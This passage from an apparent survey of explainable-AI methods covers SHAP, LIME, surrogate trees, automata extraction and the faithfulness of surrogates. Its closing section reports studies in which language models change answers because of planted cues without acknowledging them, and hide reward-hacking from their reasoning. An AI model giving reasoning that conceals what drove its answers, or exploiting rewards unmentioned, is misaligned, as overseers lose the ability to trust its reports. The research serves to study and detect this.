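One approach samples random orders, adds the features in each order, and averages the changes. Lundberg and Lee's own general-purpose estimator, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME. They showed that a weighted linear fit with no complexity penalty produces the Shapley values if each subset S, with s = |S| features, has the weight

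π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. LIME's designers chose their weights by judgement, and those weights do not in general produce Shapley values. Kernel SHAP also needed fewer queries than sampling orders for a similar level of accuracy.

The Shapley weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must be exact for the baseline and the applicant. The loan model's other two inputs each have a weight of ½. The table compares the three fits.

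| Applicant | True score | Equal weights | Halved weights | Shapley weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| (1,0) | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| (0,1) | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| (1,1) | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Income coefficient | | +0.40 | +0.33 | +0.40 |
| Default coefficient | | −0.30 | −0.37 | −0.30 |

The Shapley fit matches the scores of the applicant and the baseline exactly but misses the other two by 0.2, twice the error of the equally weighted fit. The two fits have the same coefficients because there are only two features. With three or more, the two methods generally give different coefficients.

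### What a missing feature means

The calculation above treated a missing feature as a "no". Most models can't accept a blank, so any method that removes a feature has to replace it with some value, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set of known features as the model's average output over inputs that share those feature values, E[f(z) | z_S]. This average can be hard to estimate, so a common simplification is to treat the features as independent and fill in the unknown ones with values drawn from the whole population. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), SHAP software uses a version of this simplification by default.

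Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants. Of the 500 with a high income, 50 have a past default. Of the 500 with a low income, 250 have one. The average score is 0.45. The applicant's explanation then depends on what replaces a missing feature:

| Replacement for a missing feature | Starting score | Income | Past default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No" | 0.20 | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| Values from all applicants | 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
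| Values from applicants with the same known feature | 0.45 | +0.23 | −0.38 |

Each row adds up to 0.3, but the first explains why the applicant scored higher than someone with a low income and no default, while the other two explain why the applicant scored lower than average. In the comparison with the average, the default matters more than income.

The second and third rows differ because income and defaults are related. Drawing values from all applicants (the second row) ignores this relationship, so it can test the model on combinations that seldom or never occur. Drawing only from applicants who share the known feature (the third row) avoids this, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a different model used only past defaults, with a score of 0.8 without one and 0.2 with one. Income would still get +0.06 for this applicant, because people with a high income are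 less likely to have defaulted. An explanation of what the model computes should therefore draw from all applicants, while drawing only from those who share the known feature is more suitable for describing what the applicant's features indicate about the likely score.

### Counterfactual search and anchors

Some methods explain a single decision without giving each feature a number. To find the closest counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues minimise

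λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, d measures how far the altered input x′ is from the original x, and λ sets how much importance the search gives to reaching the desired output. For the loan applicant, the search has few options. Changing only the income lowers the score to 0.1, while removing the default raises it to 0.8. The explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had never defaulted.

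Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that is sufficient for a decision, meaning that the target gives the same decision for nearly all inputs that satisfy the rule. The search tries to find the anchor that covers the most inputs. "Past default" is an anchor for the applicant's refusal, because the bank refuses everyone with a default at either income level. It covers 300 of the 1,000 applicants. Unlike a LIME coefficient, an anchor shows which other people it applies to. But it doesn't show how close the applicant came to approval.

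### Decision trees that imitate a network

A surrogate can also cover the target's behaviour on all inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes one of the best-known methods of this kind, TREPAN, which produces a decision tree, a sequence of questions in which each answer leads to another question or a final decision.

An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples and using the network to classify them. If a branch covers people with a high income and a past default, TREPAN creates random applicants who meet both conditions. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so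 it can produce unrealistic combinations, as SHAP can.

TREPAN next expands the branch where it can improve fidelity the most. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 30% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 10% of them scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it before a branch that receives 5% and disagrees on 50%, which scores 0.025.

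TREPAN's questions can test whether at least m out of n conditions are true. For the loan model, the single question "Are at least two of these true: high income, no past default?" reproduces every decision. An ordinary tree with three yes/no questions could reproduce all four scores, including the interaction.

A branch stops growing when TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs that reach it get the same decision. The user can also limit the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 questions. They tested TREPAN on four datasets:

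| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data. For protein-coding DNA they were also far smaller, averaging 10 questions instead of 155. So the network was useful even for someone who only wanted an accurate tree. But the trees have clear limits as explanations, since the one for gene promoters disagreed with the network on one test case in seven.

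Perfect fidelity is possible for some targets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes "born-again trees", a method that replaces a large collection of decision trees with the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every input. The method uses the regions into which the original trees divide the inputs, so queries alone are not enough. The search is also computationally hard.

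### Finite automata from recurrent networks

Decision trees need a fixed list of features, so they are a poor match for models that read sequences of any length. A recurrent neural network reads one symbol at a time and updates its internal state, a list of numbers, after each one. A finite automaton also moves from state to state as it reads, but it has a limited number of states. If there are few, a person can draw the whole automaton on a page.

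*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, to extract an automaton from a recurrent neural network. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

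Suppose a network accepts strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. L* finds that the network accepts the empty string and "0" but rejects "1", so reading a 1 must lead to a second state. The network also rejects "10" and accepts "11", so a 0 leaves the automaton in the second state and another 1 returns it to the first. L* then proposes this two-state automaton, which is correct.

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries approximately by comparing L*'s automaton with a second one, built by grouping similar internal states of the network. When the two automata classify a string differently, the method runs the network on that string to find which is wrong. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. If the grouping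 is wrong, the method splits a group and tries again. Because the method uses the network's internal states, it is not model induction in the strict sense.

That access made a large difference when Weiss and colleagues extracted an automaton from a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses. With their method, the automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings and handled parentheses nested eight deep. When they looked for counterexamples by random sampling, which requires only inputs and outputs, agreement was 87.12% and the automaton handled only two levels. Random strings rarely contain deeply nested parentheses, so they rarely reveal where the automaton and the network disagree.

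The counterexamples can be as useful as the automaton. One showed that the network accepted an unbalanced string, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Extraction quickly revealed that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method couldn't produce an accurate automaton for this network within 400 seconds, probably because the network had learned something too complicated for a small automaton to represent.

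Later work has extended the idea to other systems. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) learns from recorded runs instead of queries and can handle continuous numerical inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes automata with numerical weights, which can represent probabilities, as simplified models of language models. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small automata in milliseconds from records of language-model agents' steps, and uses them to predict an agent's next step or warn of a likely failure. These automata describe the usual order of an agent's steps but not why the agent chose them.

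### Rules inferred from language models

An analyst can treat a language model like any other predictor when its inputs come from a table. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026), for example, fits surrogates to a language model's medical predictions from features such as blood pressure and cholesterol. Free text is harder because it has no obvious list of features, so the analyst must first decide how to describe the text.

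Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, describe text by concepts to explain how two language models judge whether it is harmful. One judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. To explain the label, another language model proposes concepts for and against it, LIME finds the words that influenced the judge, and a further model discards any concept that those words don't support. The resulting short rule says that the question is harmful because of "cutting off heads", despite the "culinary context". Their system, GloVE, then merges many such rules into a general policy.

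Across seven datasets, the policies agreed with the judges on 57% to 98% of decisions, and 57% is not much better than guessing between two labels. The check on each concept also depends on LIME, so it is sensitive to weights and sampling, as LIME was in the loan example.

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) uses numerical ratings instead. Five language models each explained thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Each model also rated its topics on 11 qualities, such as how common or controversial a topic is. Software measured the explanations' length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity. The task is to find rules that link a topic's qualities to the properties of its explanation.

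Sovrano's algorithm, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP to estimate which qualities matter most. It then grows decision trees that favour those qualities, converts the paths through the trees into if-then rules, and uses a version of Lasso to discard most of the rules. It builds on RuleFit, an older algorithm that does the same without SHAP.

To test whether the rules were correct, Sovrano planted behaviours through hidden instructions. One instruction made the model write several paragraphs about any topic that was uncommon and at least moderately positive. For GPT-4o, RuleSHAP's top rule gave exactly these two conditions. On average, RuleSHAP's top rule exactly matched the planted one in 57% of cases, compared with 31% for RuleFit. The two methods' top rules predicted when a planted behaviour would occur almost equally well, with median correlations of 0.76 and 0.75. RuleSHAP is therefore better mainly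 at stating the right conditions, which matters for an explanation. But it still produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, too many for anyone to read as a description of the model's behaviour.

### Language models that write the surrogate

A language model can also do the induction itself. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, gave GPT-6 Astra access to 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. Astra could only run code and request predictions. It chose the queries and wrote a surrogate for each model, made of linear terms, terms that apply only above a threshold, and products of two features.

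The surrogates had an average R² of 0.976 on patients from a later period, compared with 0.959 for a standard surrogate designed by the researchers. They had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of which were products of two features. The standard surrogate had 42 terms and only two such products. The additive fits to the loan model lacked such products, so the extra terms probably explain some of the improvement. They also make the surrogates much harder to read.

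Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the 32 models, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, although its prompt did not mention planted flaws. A script written to find these kinds of flaw detected all 24. The language model is therefore most useful when nobody knows what to look for. However, it also reported many problems that failed the researchers' checks.

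Other researchers use language models to write surrogates as programs. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) studies wrong answers that people and language models gave to puzzles made of coloured grids. A language model receives a program that solves the puzzle and a wrong answer, and edits the program to reproduce that answer. The researchers accept the edited program only if its output matches the wrong answer closely enough. Each accepted program is a precise hypothesis about the mistake, but matching one answer is weak evidence because many programs could produce the same grid.

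Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, use programs to explain attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each word draws on the others. They give a language model a summary of a head's attention patterns, and it writes Python programs that try to reproduce those patterns from the text alone. They then keep the programs that best predict the head's behaviour on held-out sentences. When they replaced a quarter of the heads in three models with such programs, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. This is stronger evidence than a match between outputs, because the program has to work in place of the head inside the model. But the method uses the model's internal attention patterns, so it is not model induction in the strict sense either.

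## How far an inferred model can be trusted

Analysts usually judge a surrogate by a single fidelity score, which can be high even if the surrogate is badly wrong about the one applicant whose refusal it is meant to explain. A surrogate can also match the target's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them.

### Fidelity depends on where it is measured

Burger measures the mismatch between a surrogate g and its target f with a fidelity loss:

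D_μ(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²]

Here μ is the distribution of inputs on which the analyst wants the surrogate and the network to agree, X is an input drawn from μ, and E is the average over such inputs. If the bank's network gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying and the surrogate gives 50%, the squared difference for that applicant is 0.2² = 0.04, which is averaged with those for other applicants.

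The loss is hard to interpret by itself, because even a crude surrogate will have a low loss if the target's output hardly varies. Burger therefore also compares the surrogate with a reference predictor r:

Target-Model Skill = 1 − D_μ(g, f) / D_μ(r, f)

A skill of 1 means an exact match, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse. Burger's reference was the target's average output on the inputs used to fit the surrogate.

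In the experiment, a small neural network learned to separate two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. Burger picked 50 locations where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each location, Burger fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions on 3,000 randomly shifted copies, then compared the regression's probabilities with the network's on another 4,500 copies.

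| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Fidelity loss | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogate's loss near the explained points was twice its overall loss. The overall loss is an average over all inputs, so the 4.3% of inputs nearest each point hardly affect it. At the explained points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

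The problem will often be less severe than this design suggests. Burger chose points on the boundary between the crescents, where a straight-line surrogate fits worst, and the shifts were large relative to the crescents. The fit also gave no extra weight to nearby copies, as LIME would. But people often want borderline decisions explained, because a small change could have reversed them. And weighting nearby inputs more heavily during fitting doesn't help an analyst who then reports only the overall score.

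### Variants that could not exist

The choice of inputs also affects what the surrogate learns. Burger took 250 records from a US census dataset and created variants by adding random noise to five numerical features, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the variants were physically impossible.

Most of the impossible variants had a negative capital gain or capital loss, although neither can be below zero. If a person has zero for both, random noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 1 − ½ × ½ = 75% of variants. Burger also tried noise that preserved the correlations between features, but the share of impossible variants barely changed (73.2% against 72.9%). Drawing the variants from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible ones.

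Only 0.2% of the variants produced by LIME's own sampling were impossible, but the six features in that test did not include capital gains or losses. A separate check flagged as unusual 36% of LIME's variants and 10% of the real records that Burger had set aside.

Burger compared LIME's usual sampling with a version that drew complete records from similar people, and the feature with the largest coefficient differed in 90% of cases. LIME's usual surrogates also matched the target less well on nearby real records, with a loss of 0.017 against 0.006 for the other version. The two versions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Even a second random draw from the same pool of similar people changed the top feature in 8% of cases, which is a lot if a lender gives that feature as the reason for a refusal.

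Burger points out that someone testing a model's robustness may want unrealistic inputs. Whatever the inputs, the analyst should report the inferred model's fidelity both overall and near the applicant whose decision is being explained. A developer can also build a target model to mislead this kind of test.

### The same answers for different reasons

Researchers face a related problem with closed language models, whose internals they can't inspect. They often study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over. The open model then acts as a surrogate, although nobody fitted it to the closed model's outputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

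Each model read a short passage and answered a true-or-false question about it. Chlenski and colleagues recorded the log-odds of the answer:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

They then carried out an ablation, deleting one sentence of the prompt at a time and recording its attribution, which is the log-odds with the sentence minus the log-odds without it. For example, if a model gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 10%, the log-odds of "true" are 2.2. If deleting a sentence makes the two equally likely, the log-odds fall to 0, so the sentence has an attribution of 2.2.

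For each of the 55 pairs of models, the researchers computed the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds on 3,270 questions, and between their attributions for about 27,500 sentence deletions. The median was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead, the median for the attributions fell to 0.168.

Random variation between runs explains almost none of the disagreement. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five times and calculated that any pair would reach an agreement of at least 0.913 if noise were the only source of disagreement. To estimate how much two models could agree without responding to a sentence's content, they shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same position and role in the prompt, in questions the models had answered the same way. This left an agreement of 0.175, mostly because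 deleting the question itself moves any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage, the observed agreement was 0.404 and the shuffled agreement only 0.017, so the models share some of their reasons, but far from all of them.

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is harder to interpret. Two competent models will both have positive log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false". This alone produces a high correlation, even if their confidence on individual questions is otherwise unrelated. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so this shared pattern largely cancels out. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed:

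| Questions included | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on attributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap mostly disappears, and it reverses for questions that both models answered correctly, so the results don't show that models generally agree more about answers than about reasons. Two models can still agree on most answers while one model's attributions account for less than half of the variation in the other's. Even so, comparing answers is a sensible way to choose a surrogate, because pairs that agreed more on answers also tended to agree more on attributions (rank correlation 0.94).

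Looking inside an open model does not necessarily help to explain another model. The open models distributed their attention across the prompt very similarly (median agreement 0.904), but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. This rose to about 20% when the researchers ignored whether a sentence pushed towards "true" or "false".

A surrogate model worked much better for some questions than for others. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to explain GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most heavily on a single sentence, the most influential sentence in the passage was the same for both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other questions. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o 63% of the time, and choosing at random would match it 29% of the time.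 Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions that suited a surrogate.

This method worked mainly when Qwen answered "true", probably because a single sentence in the passage is often enough to support a "true" answer, while a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out. It also worked badly for the target's mistakes, which an auditor is likely to care about most. Across six closed or remotely hosted models, Qwen's top sentence matched the target's in 66–80% of cases when both gave the same wrong answer, but in only 40–49% when the target was wrong and Qwen was right.

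The study covers only tasks with a few fixed answers, and the closed models it tested are now old. It left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their developers don't give users the probabilities the study required. Its results apply less directly to LIME, which fits its surrogate to the target's responses to deletions. They are a stronger warning about surrogates that analysts have compared with the target only on unaltered inputs.

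### A close match that misses what the network learned

People sometimes use a surrogate to find out what a network has learned about the world, such as what drives medical costs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested whether a surrogate with high fidelity captures what makes a network more accurate than a simple model. The test uses a linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

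Here f is the network, g is the linear model that best fits the network's outputs, and Var(f(x)) is the variance of those outputs. A score of 1 means a weighted sum of the features reproduces the network exactly. The formula is the same as Burger's skill score with the network's mean output as the reference.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate had a score of 0.92, which most analysts would consider high. When Eshbaugh compared three models with the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67. Someone who wanted a readable formula for insurance costs would have done better with the directly trained linear model.

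The surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the network explained only nine percentage points more of the variation in costs than the ordinary linear model did. The missed variation could therefore contain nearly everything that made the network better. The surrogate did even worse than the ordinary linear model, probably because it also reproduced some of the network's errors.

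A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them there and on both extremes. The linearity score was about 0.65 in the middle range and almost the same in the highest-income tenth. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 lower in the highest-income tenth, because the network's own predictions had become much worse. The fidelity score did not reflect this reversal.

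A surrogate can keep some of the network's advantage. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, trees that imitated a network were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. Eshbaugh tested only linear surrogates, which can't represent interactions between features. If the aim is to explain the network's decisions, lower accuracy on the real outcomes isn't a defect, although the missing 8% could still matter to the people whose predictions depend on it.

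### What attributions cannot reveal

The experiments so far don't show whether a better choice of inputs or a more flexible surrogate would solve the problem, but for some methods and questions neither can. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that certain attributions can be no more useful than guessing for working out how a model behaves near an input.

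The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** This is the condition that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where E is the average over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but LIME does not. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

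The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of a reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and attributions do reveal their behaviour.

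A network with one feature, income, is enough to show the problem. Suppose the applicant earns £40,000 and the baseline is a person who earns £80,000. The table gives the scores from two possible networks:

| Income | £35,000 | £40,000 | £45,000 | £80,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Network B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Completeness requires income to have an attribution of 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 in both networks. But a £5,000 raise would help the applicant under network A and hurt them under network B. The attribution is based on a comparison with someone who earns £80,000, so it doesn't show how either network responds to incomes just above £40,000.

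The proof generalises this example. Whatever a model does near the applicant, raising or lowering its output further away changes the average output over the baseline, and the right change can give the attribution any value. So a model that rises near the applicant can have the same attribution as one that falls. Anyone who sees only the attribution must answer "rising" with the same probability q for both models. They are then right about the rising model with probability q and about the falling one with probability 1 − q, so they cannot do better than a coin flip on both. For models with several features, the proof uses a sum of one-feature functions, and linearity allows the same construction for each feature.

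In the language of statistical tests, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the worst-case chances of a correct answer for models with the first and the second behaviour. The same argument applies to whether a feature matters at all. If the £80,000 earner had a score of 0.5, income would have an attribution of zero in both networks, although both depend on it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work by Ruishan Liu and colleagues on clinical trials, which interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measured outcome. That inference is not safe in general.

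The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for real networks. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for randomly chosen models from a very simple one-feature family, the attribution has the wrong sign for the model's slope more than a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. One task was to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to find features to which the output was sensitive. They found the correct answers by varying one feature at a time and running the network.

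SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all of these experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images, where each pixel counted as a feature. The experiments support the theorem, but they show that failure depends on the task and the data. For example, gradients are provably reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input.

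The Shapley values still correctly divide the difference between an applicant's score and the baseline, as they did for the loan model. Problems arise when people use them to answer a different question. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes a related distinction between faithful and informative explanations. An explanation that only repeats the model's prediction is perfectly faithful, but an informative one must also give information about the model beyond that prediction.

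### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about it. An applicant needs one counterfactual query, rather than an attribution, to find out whether an income of £45,000 would be enough.

Detecting whether a feature has any effect takes more queries, but the number is predictable if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Suppose the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and that somewhere within a range of width δ it differs from its original value by ε. There must then be some difference everywhere within a distance of ε/L on either side of that point. A random query in the range therefore finds a difference with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and n queries find one with probability

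1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a difference of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries together have a 92% chance. There are no false alarms, because a feature with no effect never produces a difference. The formula assumes that the largest difference is not at the edge of the range, where a random query is less likely to find it.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features have to change together, as with the pixels of a watermark on an x-ray. For p features, the chance of success per query is (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features would need roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance of detection. By the same formula, twenty features would need about 200 million. They also prove that no method that works for every such model can do much better in the worst case. Direct queries therefore work very well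 for answering a narrow question, but they are impractical for exploring everything a large model might do. A surrogate can still help in choosing which narrow questions to ask.

### The defence of approximate explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce for a model after its training, can provide scientific knowledge even if they only approximate the model. Scientists often learn from models that they know to be false in some respects, much as a traveller can rely on a map for what it shows even though it leaves out most of the landscape.

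Oh calls the required standard "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation must be true within limits the researcher states. Researchers must know where the explanation departs from the model, and they must derive predictions from the explanation and test them. Oh excludes methods that perform no better than random attribution, so the defence is compatible with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Oh cites their work as evidence that methods designed for a specific task can succeed where general-purpose ones fail.

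Approximation also has a practical justification. Oh cites proofs by Bassan and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to find explanations that are both understandable and exactly faithful. If so, people who accepted only perfect explanations of a large network would often have none.

This defence seems right in principle, but its conditions are hard to meet. An overall fidelity score does not show where a surrogate differs from its target, so to meet Oh's standard an analyst would have to measure fidelity near the explained input, repeat the sampling, and check the surrogate's main predictions with new queries.

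One of Oh's weaker supporting arguments is a comparison with human experts, who often make good decisions but explain them inaccurately. Oh cites studies of chess players whose attention did not match their reported reasoning. But a good record is a reason to trust an expert's decisions, not the expert's explanations, and a refused applicant needs an accurate explanation.

Oh also argues that it is inconsistent to accept readable models and reject approximate explanations, because a readable model is only an approximation of the world. But while a readable model can be wrong about the world, a surrogate can also be wrong about the decision it explains, which is part of Rudin's case for readable models.

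Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an explanation may not describe how a phenomenon works, even if it describes a model perfectly and the model predicts the phenomenon perfectly. Scientists often infer that a faithful explanation of a reliable model also explains the phenomenon. But testing reliability only compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and testing faithfulness only compares the explanation with the model. Neither test checks whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way as the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

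For example, a network might predict children's reading ability from their shoe size, because older children have bigger feet and read better. A faithful explanation would report that the network relies on shoe size, even though bigger shoes do not improve reading.

A reliable model with a faithful explanation can still suggest a hypothesis about how something might work. Oh and Jin say that even this requires support from outside the model, such as an established theory, evidence from a better-understood system or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. An auditor who only wants to know how a bank's network treats applicants does not have this problem, because the auditor is studying the network itself and can experiment on it directly.

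## Whether a language model's account of its answer is faithful

A language model needs no extra component to explain itself. If a bank uses one to assess loan applications, a loan officer can ask why it recommended a refusal, and the model will write a clear and sensible reply. But the reply may have little to do with what led to the recommendation. Researchers test for this in two main ways. They plant a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions the cue, or they check whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

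### Why a fluent explanation can be wrong

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that text produced this way is not an explanation, because a real explanation would refer to the training data, weights or internal activity that produced the answer. If the model has no access to these while it writes, the text cannot reflect them. Sarkar gives the example of lawyers in New York who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and that legal databases contained them.

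The argument depends on a condition that may not hold. The same network writes the answer and the explanation, and while writing the explanation it can draw on internal values it computed for earlier words in the conversation. Those values could include some information about how it reached the answer. Sarkar also counts LIME and SHAP as explanations with a real basis in the model's mechanism, although both work from inputs and outputs and can be unfaithful too.

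Training gives a better reason to expect errors in a language model's explanations, much as it did for the bank's text component, which learned from loan officers' letters. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Later training rewards responses that people rate highly, or final answers that pass a program's check. Neither stage compares the model's explanation with the computation that produced its answer.

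### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The model generates its answer with this text as part of its input, so the reasoning can affect the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have affected it, and can at best describe what did affect it. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, often thousands of words, which users may see in full, in summary or not at all.

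Reasoning written before an answer can still be irrelevant to it. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by truncating Claude models' chains of thought, inserting mistakes into them and paraphrasing them. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is corrupted, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the answers depended on the reasoning substantially more in some tasks than in others.

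A chain of thought can also determine the answer but omit what shaped the chain. Suppose a loan file includes a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model writes three paragraphs about the applicant's debts, doesn't mention the note, and concludes that the bank should refuse the loan. The conclusion follows from the paragraphs, but without the note the model might have written about the applicant's steady income instead.

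### Planting a cue

Researchers can look for such omissions by adding the note themselves. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer that the cue suggested.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the cue.

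The result is the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledged the cue. If a model switches its answer on 200 questions and acknowledges the cue on 50 of them, its result is 25%.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young describes it, they put the correct answer in the same position in every worked example in a prompt, or attributed an answer to an authority. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. The models they tested are long obsolete, but the test design became standard.

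Chen, Benton and colleagues applied this test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long account is not necessarily a complete one. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised these acknowledgement rates modestly before they levelled off. When training taught models to exploit cues to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These training results support the worry that ordinary training has little effect on whether a model's account is faithful.

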